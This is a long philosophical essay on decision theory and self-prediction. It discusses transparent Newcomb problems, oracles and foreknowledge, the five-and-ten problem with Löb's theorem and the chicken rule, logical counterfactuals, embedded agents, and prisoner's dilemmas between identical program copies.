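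Most people are less contrary than Bob. Someone might defy a forecast only if she discovered that the forecaster wanted to manipulate her. The woman who was considering adoption had no reason to prove her friend wrong. Another agent might always do what people tell him he will do. Either forecast about him would come true if someone announced it, but no one could learn from it what he would have done without it.

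### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. Box A holds $1,000, and box B holds either $1 million or nothing. The player can see whether the predictor put the million in B, and so what he forecast, before she chooses. She can take both boxes or only B, and her choice can depend on whether B is full or empty, so she has four possible policies.

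| Player's policy | Forecast "only B", so B is full | Forecast "both", so B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Always take only B | Right; she gets $1,000,000 | Wrong; she gets $0 |
| Always take both | Wrong; she gets $1,001,000 | Right; she gets $1,000 |
| Only B if it is full, both if it is empty | Right; she gets $1,000,000 | Right; she gets $1,000 |
| Both if B is full, only B if it is empty | Wrong; she gets $1,001,000 | Wrong; she gets $0 |

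If the player makes the same choice whether B is full or empty, exactly one forecast about her is correct. If she takes only B when it is full and both boxes when it is empty, either forecast about her is correct. The predictor's accuracy then doesn't determine whether she gets $1,000,000 or $1,000, so the problem needs another rule for what he puts in B. If she takes both boxes when B is full and only B when it is empty, she is in Bob's position, and every forecast about her is wrong.

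Calling this predictor infallible is therefore a claim about the players as well as about him. He might never have made a mistake because nobody with Bob's temperament has ever played, but he couldn't be right about every possible player. If 5 per cent of players follow the last policy, he can't be right more than 95 per cent of the time, however well he understands them. Assuming that he is merely very reliable doesn't avoid the problem. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) notes that a player with the last policy also falsifies the claim that the predictor is right in 99 per cent of cases about people who make each choice.

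One remedy is to forbid the last policy. That paper instead changes what the predictor forecasts. He fills B if and only if he predicts that the player would take only B *on seeing it full*. In principle, he can then be right about everyone. For example, a player who would take both boxes if B were full, but only B if it were empty, will find it empty and leave with nothing. His forecast is still correct, because it was about what she would do if B were full.

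Forecasts of this kind are harder to check, because nobody sees what players who find B empty would have done if it had been full. In Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, everyone who has seen a full box has taken only that box. Some players who saw an empty box were indignant about the prediction, but the predictor's record with the others suggests that they were probably wrong about what they would have done.

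### Choosing in front of a full box

Suppose a player sees the million in box B. CDT recommends taking both boxes, since her choice can't remove the million. EDT does too, because taking both is no longer evidence that B is empty. Her credence that the million is there is 1 whichever option she supposes she takes, so taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking only B is worth $1,000,000.

She might also be 99 per cent sure that she will take only B, because nearly everyone who has seen a full box has done so. This doesn't change either calculation. Pruss (2025) considers someone who knows what the predictor did and agrees with his prediction that she will take only one box. Pruss thinks she should obviously take both, and that it isn't unusual for her to predict she won't, since weakness of will is common.

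As Arbital points out, a follower of EDT who reasons this way will rarely see a full box, because the predictor will foresee that she would take both. So the complaint "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", which one-boxers direct at CDT in the standard problem, applies to EDT here. Arbital instead favours *logical decision theory*, a family of theories that includes functional decision theory. Some of these theories compare policies from the player's position before she saw the box, and the policy of taking only B when it is full wins the million. This is a good reason to adopt the policy before the predictor makes his forecast. It is less clear why a player who can already see the million should give up $1,000 to follow it. But both sides can agree that she is able to take one box or both.

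She might deny this if she believed the predictor was infallible. She could reason that he has forecast one-boxing and is never wrong, so she can't take both boxes. This is the mistake that the confusion claim describes. If the predictor is right, she will leave box A behind, but she could still pick it up, and would if she wanted the extra $1,000 enough.

If she is certain that the predictor is right, however, she faces the familiar problem that EDT can't value an option with an option-credence of 0. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* discusses the same difficulty in Parfit's Hitchhiker, where a driver gives a stranded traveller a lift only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him in town. If the driver never makes a mistake, a traveller who never pays never reaches town, so asking what such a traveller should do there is contradictory. The question makes sense again if the driver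 picks up even one non-payer in 10,000 by mistake.

A player could also exploit an accurate forecast. Arbital describes a player who has until the end of the day to choose and resolves to take only B if and only if the stock market rises. If she finds B full, she can infer that the market will rise and buy shares before it does. She can infer this because a predictor who foresees her choice has to foresee whatever it depends on.

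### News from the future

This predictor still works from evidence about the past and present. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow instead considers *foreknowledge*, which he defines as a belief about the future that amounts to knowledge and is caused by the future event itself. He calls any source of foreknowledge, such as a reliable crystal ball or a time traveller, an oracle. Like Nozick, Neal excludes from Newcomb's problem any predictor who can see the future. In 1981 Lewis wrote that decisions made with foreknowledge are "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems".

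Some versions of CDT can recommend a bet that you know you will lose. For example, a ticket costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and an oracle has told you that it will land tails. To work out what would happen if you bet, these versions use the chance of heads, which is still 50 per cent. Betting then has an expected gain of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, so they recommend it.

In 2012, Huw Price used decisions like this one to argue that causalists should adopt a subjectivist theory of causation. On his theory, as Gallow reports it, you have causal control over past events that are correlated with your choice. Suppose Santa has left a toy for either you or your sister and a lump of coal for the other. You have a decorative sticker, and the oracle says that the gift you put it on contains the toy. Price holds that putting the sticker on your own gift would cause Santa to have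 given you the toy. CDT would then agree with EDT that you should put it there.

Gallow thinks that neither case gives causalists a reason to change their theory. In the case of the bet, he thinks the mistake lies in how some of them work out what would happen if you bet. If you turn down a bet on heads and the coin lands heads, you would certainly have won by betting, even though the chance of heads was only 50 per cent. Your decision has no effect on how the coin lands, so we should hold its landing fixed. In the case at issue, you know that the coin will land tails, so under CDT betting is worth −$50 and you should refuse.

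Gallow treats the sticker like any other sign of good news. If the toy is worth 100 to you and you are 60 per cent likely to put the sticker on your own gift, you should be 60 per cent confident that you have the toy. CDT therefore gives both placements a value of 60, while EDT values putting it on your gift at 100 and on your sister's at 0. You control how confident you should be that you have the toy, but not whether you have it. To avoid confusing the two, he suggests imagining a friend who can see inside the gifts. Whatever the friend sees, they would think it pointless for you to pay $90 to put the sticker on your own gift.

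This is a good reply to Price from someone who already accepts two-boxing. It won't persuade a defender of EDT, who never thought the sticker would affect the past and can accept everything the friend sees.

### Certain, but still under your control

Gallow also discusses the reverse situation, in which you control whether something happens but not how confident you should be that it will. Suppose you have to flip one of two coins. The black coin lands heads two times in three, and if you flip it, you win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails. The white coin lands tails two times in three, and no money depends on it. An oracle says that the coin you flip will land tails.

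Gallow denies that you know you will get tails whatever you do, which is the seemingly obvious reason to flip the white coin. You do know that you will get tails. But if you flip the white coin, the oracle's report was about that coin and is no evidence of how the black one would have landed. Flipping the black coin instead would have had an expected gain of (2/3) × $90 − (1/3) × $90 = $30.

Let b be your option-credence in flipping black. If you do flip black, you will lose $90, and if you flip white, flipping black would have been worth $30. CDT therefore values flipping black at

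b × (−90) + (1 − b) × 30 = 30 − 120b dollars,

and flipping white at $0. It recommends black if b is below 1/4 and white if b is above 1/4. Under EDT, black is worth −$90 and white $0, so you should flip white. As in Death in Damascus, whichever option you become confident of choosing looks worse than the other under CDT.

In another of Gallow's cases, CDT supports whatever you expect to do. A pauper has to go into battle tomorrow. He has a 90 per cent chance of surviving if he spends his life savings on armour and a 10 per cent chance if he doesn't. An oracle tells him that he will survive. Gallow sets the value of surviving at 10 and of keeping the savings at 1. Let c be the pauper's option-credence in buying the armour. If he is going to buy it, going without would have been worth only 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. If he isn't, buying it would have been worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. CDT gives these values:

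buy: 10c + 9(1 − c) = 9 + c

don't buy: 2c + 11(1 − c) = 11 − 9c.

He should buy the armour if c is above 0.2 and keep his money if it is below. EDT values buying at 10 and not buying at 11, so it recommends keeping the money.

A fatalist would also tell the pauper to save his money, on the grounds that he will survive whether or not he buys armour. But the oracle said only that he will survive. If he buys the armour, it will probably be what saves him. The fatalist treats an outcome that is certain as if the pauper's decision could not affect it, which is the error Hieronymi identified. The confusion claim describes a closely related mistake about an option rather than an outcome.

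The case for EDT's advice doesn't depend on this error. A follower of EDT can agree that the armour might save him and still point out that he is sure to survive if he relies on the oracle and goes without armour. So EDT and CDT still disagree, and in both cases CDT's advice depends on the agent's option-credence.

Gallow accepts that this dependence is a flaw in CDT, and elsewhere he has explored revisions to remove it. He claims that Death in Damascus already shows the flaw without foreknowledge. He is right, but the two coins make it look worse. If you are nearly sure that you will flip white, CDT recommends flipping black, even though you know that you will lose $90 if you do. The recommendation changes as you start to follow it, but this doesn't help someone who acts at once.

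### When the oracle names your choice

You can learn what you will choose from some news about the future. Suppose smoking causes cancer by blackening the lungs, and you are very confident that nothing else blackens them. An oracle tells you that a future medical test will show your lungs are black. The philosopher Reuben Stern, who introduced a version of this case in 2021, thinks you may as well smoke, since you already know your lungs will blacken whatever you do.

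Gallow replies that you don't know this. If you smoke, your lungs will blacken because you smoked, and they would have stayed healthy if you hadn't. If you find yourself refraining, you should start to suspect that the oracle was wrong or that you misheard her, so you shouldn't take what she told you for granted while you decide.

He also argues that Stern's theory, on which you hold foreknowledge fixed when comparing options, gives bad advice in simpler cases. Suppose you can have either $1 or $100, and an oracle says that in ten minutes you will be $100 richer. If you hold the prediction fixed, then even when you suppose that you take the $1, you suppose that you will be $100 richer. So Stern's theory permits taking the $1.

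Now suppose the oracle says that you will take the $1. Gallow thinks you should still take the $100, because the announcement doesn't change what you want or what each choice would bring about. If you think the oracle is right 99 per cent of the time, your option-credence in taking the $100 may fall to 0.01, but EDT and CDT still value that option at $100 and the alternative at $1. If you take the $1 and protest that your choice was inevitable, Gallow answers that it was known but not inevitable. You could have deliberated, noticed that $100 is better and formed the intention to take it. As you reached for the money, you would have become steadily less confident that the oracle was right.

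So hearing the forecast leaves both options open, even though it changes how likely you think you are to take each one. It would also leave them open for Bob, who likes to spite the oracle. If she told him that he would take the $1, he would take the $100, so she can't have seen him take the $1. If she told him that he would take the $100, he would take the $1.

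## The five-and-ten problem: an agent that reasons about its own action

An agent that can read its own source code may be able to work out what it is going to do without an oracle, and it can then go wrong even in a very easy choice. In the *five-and-ten problem*, a program whose only goal is to get as much money as possible can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should obviously take the $10. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a sensible-looking program that takes the $5, and shows that giving it more time to reason doesn't help.

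The program acts on what it can prove. It has its own code and the code of a second program, the "universe", which pays out whatever sum the first program takes. It spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

"If I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y",

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Since taking 10 would in fact pay 10, one would expect the search to fail and the program to take the $10.

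### How the program proves its way to $5

One sentence of this form, called the bad sentence here, is "If I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0." In standard logic, "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. So if the program doesn't take the $10, the second half of the bad sentence is true, even though it looks false, and so is "if I take 10, I get a million."

Suppose there were a proof of the bad sentence within reach of the search. Then:

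1. The program would find the proof, see that 5 is more than 0, and take the $5.
2. The universe would pay 5, so the first half of the sentence would be true.
3. The program would not have taken the $10, so the second half would be true because its condition was false.
4. The whole sentence would therefore be true.

The program can go through these steps itself, because it has both pieces of code. It can therefore prove that if the bad sentence is provable, it is true. This doesn't yet show that the sentence is provable. The missing step comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. In plain words, if a system can prove "if this sentence is provable, then it is true", it can prove the sentence itself. With □X for "X is provable", the theorem is

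□(□X → X) → □X.

The proof uses a sentence S that amounts to "if S is provable, then X." Suppose S is provable. Then the system can prove S, and it can also prove that S is provable, so it can prove X. We assume that X is true if it is provable. So if S is provable, X is true, which is what S means. The system can carry out this reasoning, so it can prove S. Since S is then provable, X follows.

If X is the bad sentence, the theorem implies that the program will, given enough time, prove it and take the $5. The program proves nothing false, because the bad sentence is true of a program that takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof "spurious", since the program takes the $5 because it has proved a low value for the $10, and that value holds only because the program takes the $5. The program won't learn from the mistake, because it never finds out what the $10 would have paid.

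This program may seem biased towards the $5, since it takes the $5 when it finds a suitable proof and the $10 only by default. Demski and Garrabrant therefore consider another program that searches for any proof about the two payoffs, starting with the shortest, and takes whichever bill the proof shows to be worth more. It takes the $10 if the universe's code is simple, because the honest proof is very short. But if someone rewrote that code to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the honest proof would become longer, while the spurious one would hardly grow.

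The wiki entry *5-and-10* gives two informal versions of the problem. In one, the program supposes that it takes the $5 and, since it always takes the larger sum, concludes that $5 must be more than $10. In the other, it reasons that it will never take the $5, because $10 is more. A false statement implies anything, so taking the $5 implies an arbitrarily high payoff, and the program takes the $5. This contradicts its conclusion that it never would, so its reasoning must contain an error. The version with Löb's theorem is more troubling because every line of the proof is correct.

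### "I will not" and "I cannot"

The program could have taken the $10, because its code contains a line that does so, and that line would have run if the search had found nothing. Taking the $10 is therefore an option in much the sense that Schwarz's account of ability requires, since a different result of the program's reasoning would have led to a different act.

The program goes wrong when it uses the bad sentence to compare the bills. The second half is true only because the program doesn't take the $10, so it contains no information about what the $10 is worth. By relying on it, the program treats an option it won't take as if it were impossible and any claim about it were true. The program never concludes that it can't take the $10, only that the $10 would pay nothing. The confusion claim is still right about this case, and anyone can check the error line by line.

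Blocking that step removes the failure. A program that looked up what the universe pays for an output of 10, without using any premise about its own output, would find that it pays $10 and would take the $10.

Only one output is consistent with a fixed program's code, but we can't infer from this which output is better, so the program can't use this fact in place of a comparison. A critic might object that supposing any other output means supposing a contradiction, since the output follows from the code. But this is also true of a program that compares the bills correctly. Taking the $5 would contradict that program's code, and it still takes the $10 because $10 is more.

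### When the probability is exactly zero

EDT has trouble at the same point even without proofs. If an agent is certain that it will take the $5, its credence in getting $10 given that it takes the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined. EDT therefore can't assign a value to taking the $10, just as it couldn't assign one to refusing for the woman who was certain she would adopt.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that a standard Bayesian agent that knows its own code can hardly avoid such certainty. Probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, and it is a logical truth that the agent's code produces the output it does.

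One repair is to treat conditional credences as basic instead of defining them as ratios. This works for a diner who is certain she will order the fish, because she can suppose without contradiction that she orders the lamb. It helps less with a program whose code rules out the alternative output. CDT can still assign the $10 bill a value of 10, based on a hypothetical intervention that makes the program take it, but the program in that hypothetical does something its code rules out.

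Even a program that knows its code perfectly can't be sure that its hardware will work, so perhaps no real agent is completely certain of what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a little uncertainty makes the conditional credences defined, but it doesn't make them sensible. In their example, an agent almost always takes the left-hand path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and then it would be insane, with many other bad consequences. If the agent always goes left because it expects those consequences from going right, it has made a mistake.

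The same thing can happen with the bills. Suppose an agent's option-credence in taking the $10 is 0.001, and 0.0009 of this is for a malfunction in which it also destroys the money. Under EDT, taking the $10 is then worth 0.1 × $10 + 0.9 × $0 = $1, so the agent takes the $5. If its option-credence were 0.5, with the same 0.0009 for a malfunction, taking the $10 would be worth about $9.98. The low option-credence does harm by changing what taking the $10 would indicate, even though the agent doesn't think the act is impossible.

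### Acting at random and playing chicken

Another repair is *epsilon-exploration*, in which the agent takes a random action with some small probability, epsilon. If it faces the same choice many times, it will sometimes take each bill and learn what each is worth. But it will keep taking the worse option occasionally even after it has learned to take the $10. If it takes the $5 one time in a hundred, it loses 5 cents per choice on average.

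The agent must also be unable to foresee when it will explore. Otherwise, it might treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones. Demski and Garrabrant suggest preventing this by having the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take.

They object that exploration shows an agent the results of acting at random, when it wants to know the results of acting deliberately. These can differ if its deliberate acts are predictable and its random ones aren't. They imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's source code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. A random theft might pay, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or might not think a single lapse worth punishing. But the interviewer wouldn't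 hire an applicant who concluded from this that stealing pays and made a habit of it.

The *chicken rule*, or "playing chicken with the universe", applies the same idea to proofs. If the program proves that it won't do something, it does that thing at once. If its proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, the program can never prove that it won't take the $10, because it would then take the $10 and make the proof's conclusion false.

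This undermines the first step of the argument for taking the $5. A proof of the bad sentence no longer guarantees that the program takes the $5, because the program might already have found a proof that it won't take the $10, and therefore taken the $10. If it searches much longer for proofs about its own action than for proofs about payoffs, it can't rule this out in time. Like Bob, who defies every prediction he hears, the program makes some predictions about itself impossible to prove. The rule could be dangerous if the proof system contained an error, because a program that mistakenly proved it wouldn't burn the money would then burn it.

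The forum post *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that spurious reasoning can get around the chicken rule. It describes an agent that pictures a number just before choosing it and at no other time. From scans of the agent's brain, someone might prove that it will picture 5 without first proving that it will take the $5. But if it took the $10, it would picture 10. Supposing it takes the $10 therefore leads to a contradiction, from which any payoff follows, without triggering the rule. The post makes the same argument with a perfect predictor's forecast in place of the mental picture.

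This objection seems to miss an inference. If the agent will picture only 5, and would picture 10 if it took the $10, one more step proves that the agent won't take the $10. A chicken rule with a long enough search would find this proof too, and the agent would take the $10, so the evidence from the scans would turn out to be wrong. The objection does work against a rule that checks only the conclusions the agent has already drawn.

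The post's broader and stronger complaint is that the chicken rule is a "hack" that avoids one contradiction without explaining how to work out what an option would lead to. One commenter found it more natural to imagine two possible worlds, one where the agent pictures and takes 5 and one where it pictures and takes 10. A good agent should surely make that comparison, but the rule doesn't specify how to construct the second world.

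### Reasons that may not mention the choice

The philosopher Haim Gaifman had proposed a more general restriction in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (1999), which compares certain choices with the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). In his puzzle of the Irrational Man, Adam can take one box for $10 or two boxes for $20, and the completely trustworthy Mr Z. promises him an extra $100 if he chooses irrationally. Taking one box looks irrational, but if Adam does it to get the bonus, the choice is rational and he forfeits the bonus. The same goes for taking two. Gaifman concludes that the promise can't play any part in Adam's reasoning, and that Adam should take the $20.

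His *acyclicity principle* is that your reasons for choosing A may refer to A but not to your choosing A. He allows an exception for signals to other people, such as going to the airport to meet a friend just so that she will know you chose to come.

In a more realistic case, Eve is deciding whether to lend money to Clive. The values are 13 if he repays her with interest, 7 if he repays only the loan, −16 if the money is lost and 0 if she refuses. Her own probabilities for the three outcomes of lending are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Cassandra, who is good at predicting people, puts them at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and advises against the loan, but she also predicts that Eve will make it. Eve gives Cassandra's opinion a weight of 0.8 and her own a weight of 0.2. The combined probabilities are 0.3, 0.28 and 0.42, and lending is worth

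0.3 × 13 + 0.28 × 7 − 0.42 × 16 = −0.86.

So Eve should refuse. But refusing would make Cassandra's second prediction false. If this lowered Cassandra's weight to 0.7, lending would be worth 0.36, and Eve should lend. Lending would make the prediction true and raise Cassandra's weight above 0.8, so Eve should refuse. Gaifman avoids this circularity by forbidding Eve to use her choice as evidence about an expert while she is using the expert's advice to make it. Under this rule, she should refuse the loan and count the failed prediction only when she judges Cassandra's reliability in the future.

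Gaifman argues that his principle supports Levi and Spohn. An estimate of how likely you are to choose A refers to your choosing A, so it can't be among your reasons. You also can't know your choice while you deliberate, because knowing it would end the deliberation. He allows one harmless kind of foreknowledge. A friend may know what you want and calculate faster than you do. If she announces that you will choose A, you can choose it without finishing the calculation yourself, because you are only using her as a calculator.

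This supports a weaker claim than the crowding-out thesis. Gaifman calls option-credences harmless as long as they are positive and don't affect the deliberation, since an agent could redistribute them among the options without changing any conditional credence. His principle restricts what may count as a reason. He also agrees with Levi that an option the agent has ruled out isn't feasible. The five-and-ten program gives grounds for doubting this, because it could have taken the $10 even though it had proved that it wouldn't.

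The principle correctly explains what is wrong with the spurious proof, in which the program decides against taking the $10 based on the premise that it won't take it. The principle is harder to turn into code, because the program would have to recognise every premise that depends on its own output, including disguised ones such as a fact about a mental picture.

Gaifman requires an agent to decide which events her choice has no bearing on, and to treat those events as probabilistically independent of her choice. A Newcomb player who judges that her choice has no bearing on the opaque box would then take both boxes even under EDT. But Gaifman asks whether she can make that judgment when all the evidence shows that one-boxers find the money. The dispute between EDT and CDT thus becomes a dispute about what "bearing" means.

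### What if the program had a different output?

A *logical counterfactual* is a claim about what would follow if a fixed program gave an output other than the one it gives. Ordinary counterfactuals are easier to understand because we can imagine a slightly different past, such as one in which a match stayed dry. But no change to the past would make a fixed program give a different output for the same input, just as no change would make 7 an even number. Theories in which an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure, such as functional decision theory, need some account of logical counterfactuals.

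Demski and Garrabrant explain why the question seems easy from outside. When we describe the five-and-ten problem, we leave a gap for the agent, so we can try different programs in it and see that one that takes the $10 does better. An agent inside the problem doesn't see a gap, because its own code already fills it. Demski and Garrabrant consider the possibility that there are no correct logical counterfactuals, but they think this would still leave unexplained how intelligent agents manage to take the $10.

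A person who knows she will take the $10 may have odd beliefs about taking the $5, such as that she would do it only if she were blind. These beliefs are harmless because they favour the $10, which she should take anyway. A formal agent can have equally absurd beliefs about taking the $10, and these can lead it to take the $5.

The forum post *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* says that it doesn't strictly make sense to ask what the world would be like if a function had a different output. It describes two ways to replace the question. One is to suppose the false output anyway and block the harmful deductions, as the chicken rule does. The other, which the post favors, is to imagine a similar function that does have that output and substitute it wherever the original appears.

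To find the alternatives, the agent forgets, or pretends to forget, some of what it knows about itself. In the five-and-ten problem, it forgets everything except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 with probability 1 − p. Its expected payoff is then

5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p,

which is highest when p is 0. The agent takes the $10 without ever having to explore at random. On this view, the chicken rule is a trick that lets an agent act as though it had forgotten.

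It is hard to decide what the agent should forget. The post considers a transparent Newcomb problem followed by a second choice. Players who took one box choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and players who took both choose between nothing and $10 million. If the agent forgets that it wants as much money as possible, it can't predict its second choice, so it can't evaluate the first. The post solves this by comparing whole plans. The best plan is to take both boxes and then the $10 million, for a total of $10,001,000, compared with $1,002,000 for the best plan that starts with one box. However, the post says it has no general method for deciding what the agent should forget.

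A commenter offered the motto that decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent. The motto gets the order of explanation right, although the post's author found it strange to speak of making an outcome inconsistent if it was inconsistent all along. Taking the $5 is inconsistent with a well-designed program's code because the code compares the bills and favours the larger one. The five-and-ten program reverses this order by starting from the inconsistency and using it to compare the bills.

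### Choosing among predictions that come true

An agent that can't avoid predicting itself can perhaps use its predictions to decide. *On decision-prediction fixed points* proposes that if an agent models its own thoughts well enough, predicting its action amounts to choosing it. A prediction is a *fixed point* if the agent would make it true by accepting it. For example, someone who believes she is competent may work at improving and become competent, while someone who believes she is incompetent may give up and stay incompetent. The post suggests that an agent often has several such predictions and that its real decision is to pick the best.

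This resembles Velleman's account of decisions as beliefs that make themselves true, with Löb's theorem added. An agent that believes "if I can prove this claim, it is true" will eventually believe the claim. The post acknowledges that agents might acquire spurious or even contradictory beliefs in this way, and recommends choosing the most productive ones. It also says that *akrasia*, or acting against one's better judgement, should not exist in an agent that can predict itself well enough.

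Commenters objected that someone can know exactly what she will do and still wish she would do something else. One described a person as two agents in one head, one that writes blog posts and one that likes lying in bed. Predicting that the lazy one will win doesn't get the person out of bed. The post's author replied that failing to work around one's own weakness is a failure of knowledge. This is unconvincing, because Professor Procrastinate predicts her own conduct very well, and the prediction helps her decide whether to accept the work but doesn't stop her from putting it off.

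Another critic pointed out that he can know exactly what a chess program will do and still ask what would happen if it made a different move. The author answered that, for a reasoner who knew all the logical facts, supposing a different move would make everything provable, so counterfactuals need some uncertainty. This is the five-and-ten problem again, and the fixed-point proposal doesn't solve it, because "I will take the $5" is a fixed point for the program that finds the spurious proof. To pick the $10 instead, the program must already be able to compare the results of taking each bill. That comparison requires logical counterfactuals, and the author admits to having no idea what those will look like.

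Demski and Garrabrant note that a predictor that announces its forecasts can control an agent that tends to do as predicted, by choosing which of several self-consistent forecasts to announce. The agent has some protection, because how it responds to forecasts determines which ones are self-consistent, as in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

### Agents that predict themselves along with the world

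Another way to avoid logical counterfactuals is to let the agent be unsure which program it is. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a mathematical theory of such agents. A conventional learning agent has hypotheses about its environment and treats its own behaviour as separate. An *embedded* agent has hypotheses about whole universes, and each hypothesis describes both the environment and the agent's behaviour in it. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and learns from both.

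Suppose an agent and another machine from the same factory are each about to act boldly or cautiously. The agent thinks the factory is equally likely to make bold machines, which act boldly 90 per cent of the time, or cautious ones, which act boldly 10 per cent of the time. If the agent supposes that it acts boldly, its credence that the factory makes bold machines rises to 0.9. Its credence that the other machine acts boldly is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it supposes that it acts cautiously, that credence is 0.18. Each machine's action is evidence about which kind of machine the factory makes, and so about how the other will act, even though neither influences the other.

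An agent that chooses by these conditional credences follows EDT. An agent that follows CDT would use a credence of 0.5 for both actions, because its action can't affect the other machine. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that a model of this kind could work with either rule. They choose EDT because it gives agents new ways to cooperate, and because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions. So the paper does not prove that an agent that predicts itself has to follow EDT.

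Self-prediction alone does not make EDT and CDT diverge. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent whose initial beliefs about itself are independent of its beliefs about the environment will behave exactly like a conventional agent. The difference comes from a connection between the two sets of beliefs. They argue that such a connection is reasonable because a universe containing similar agents takes less information to describe than one in which every agent is different. An agent that gives simpler universes a higher initial probability will therefore always connect its own behaviour with its environment to some extent.

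Because it follows EDT, the ideal agent in the paper ignores its option-credences when it plans. Agents with less foresight use self-predictions to estimate how they will behave after the present choice. This fits Rabinowicz's view that people need credences about their future choices, and Spohn and Levi have no reason to object to how the ideal agent reasons about its present choice.

The paper's main result about prediction concerns agents that predict each other. Suppose one agent forms a theory of a second and chooses the best response to it. The second agent then needs a theory that includes this response, which may change its own behaviour, so the first agent needs a new theory, and so on. Adding each new behaviour to the other agent's list of hypotheses never ends the process. Meulemans and colleagues construct a set of hypotheses that already includes universes containing agents that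 reason with the same set. They prove that these agents' predictions of themselves and each other come to match what happens. The agents are mathematical ideals, but the result shows that agents can predict each other accurately while each chooses what it considers best.

These agents have been described as acting as if their actions decided which universe they lived in. If every hypothesis is deterministic, each action rules out the universes in which the agent does something else, and the agent takes the action that leaves the best universes. The agent doesn't change which universe is real, and it doesn't need to suppose that a fixed program gives a different output, because it is choosing between hypotheses about which program it is.

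To avoid dividing by zero, Meulemans and colleagues require a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning the agent gives every possible sequence of actions and observations a positive probability. Including one completely random universe among its hypotheses is enough. This makes every conditional credence defined but, as in the case of the cosmic ray, not necessarily accurate. The proof that predictions come to match reality covers only what the agent experiences. Meulemans and colleagues describe how a conventional agent can become trapped by a dogmatic belief that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous, since it never tests the belief. Their convergence proof doesn't rule out the same trap for an embedded agent. If the agent was nearly sure that the $10 bill would pay nothing, it would keep taking the $5, because it would expect to lose about $5 by trying the $10 even once.

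## Identical agents and bets on the past

Two machines from the same factory usually act alike, but one may be bold when the other is cautious. That can't happen if both are exact copies of a deterministic program and receive exactly the same inputs. Suppose you are such a program. On Monday an engineer copies you and runs the copy in a distant room identical to yours. On Friday each of you can either send the other $1,000,000 (*cooperate*) or take $1,000 for yourself (*defect*). You care only about your own money, and you receive:

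| | Your copy cooperates | Your copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be richer if both cooperated than if both defected. Lewis argued in 1979 that such games are Newcomb problems. Here the payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the copy's act replacing the prediction.

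Under CDT you should defect, since nothing you do can affect your copy's choice in the other room. As in Newcomb's problem, defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever you expect your copy to do. If you are 1 per cent confident that your copy will cooperate, for example, cooperating is worth $10,000 and defecting $11,000. Under EDT, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000.

The argument for cooperating is that, unless a computer malfunctions, your copy will press whichever button you press. Whatever you write on the whiteboard in your room will also appear on the one in your copy's room. Rolling dice won't make the boards differ, because identical dice will land the same way in both rooms. So two of the four outcomes in the table can't occur, and you will get $1,000,000 if you cooperate or $1,000 if you defect. You should never expect the $10,000 that CDT gives as the value of cooperating.

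A defector can object that this argument proves too much. Your program is deterministic, so only one of the two remaining outcomes is possible. If your code leads to defection, supposing that you both cooperate is as contradictory as supposing that your acts differ.

However, the two impossibilities have different sources. The set-up alone rules out the two agents acting differently, whatever your program does with Friday's inputs. It rules out joint cooperation only if your reasoning ends in defection, and you haven't finished reasoning. If you dismissed cooperation as impossible before then, you would repeat the mistake of the program that took the $5.

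The argument is also the same before and after the copying. On Monday morning, a follower of CDT would gladly bind herself to cooperate, because the engineer would then copy her commitment along with the rest of her. Without that commitment, she defects on Friday. Being unsure which copy she is doesn't help CDT here, because in either room cooperating costs her $1,000 and benefits only the other copy. Similar uncertainty did help CDT when a Newcomb player might have been the predictor's simulation.

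### Three descriptions of the same choice

Defenders of *acausal control* say that you control what your copy does, even though no signal passes between the rooms. Some extend this claim to the past. Suppose someone locks away another copy of your program on Monday and runs it on Saturday with Friday's inputs. It will press the button you pressed. On this view, your choice on Friday settled what the program had been set to do since Monday, though it altered nothing in the locked room. These defenders find this no more mysterious than controlling the future in a deterministic world, where the future was also fixed before you chose.

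The word "control" misleadingly suggests that this relation runs one way, as it does between a driver and a car. Your copy has as good a claim to control you as you have to control it, so it is more accurate to say that one program determines both acts.

A causalist can accept everything about the whiteboards and still say that you control only your own button. On this view, the copy's act will match yours, but you don't cause it, so you should hold it fixed when you compare your options. But holding it fixed while varying your own act means considering outcomes that the set-up excludes.

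Others say that you learn what your copy does by making your own choice, and that you neither control the copy nor need to hold its act fixed. They agree with defenders of acausal control that you should cooperate, but disagree with them about what choosing is.

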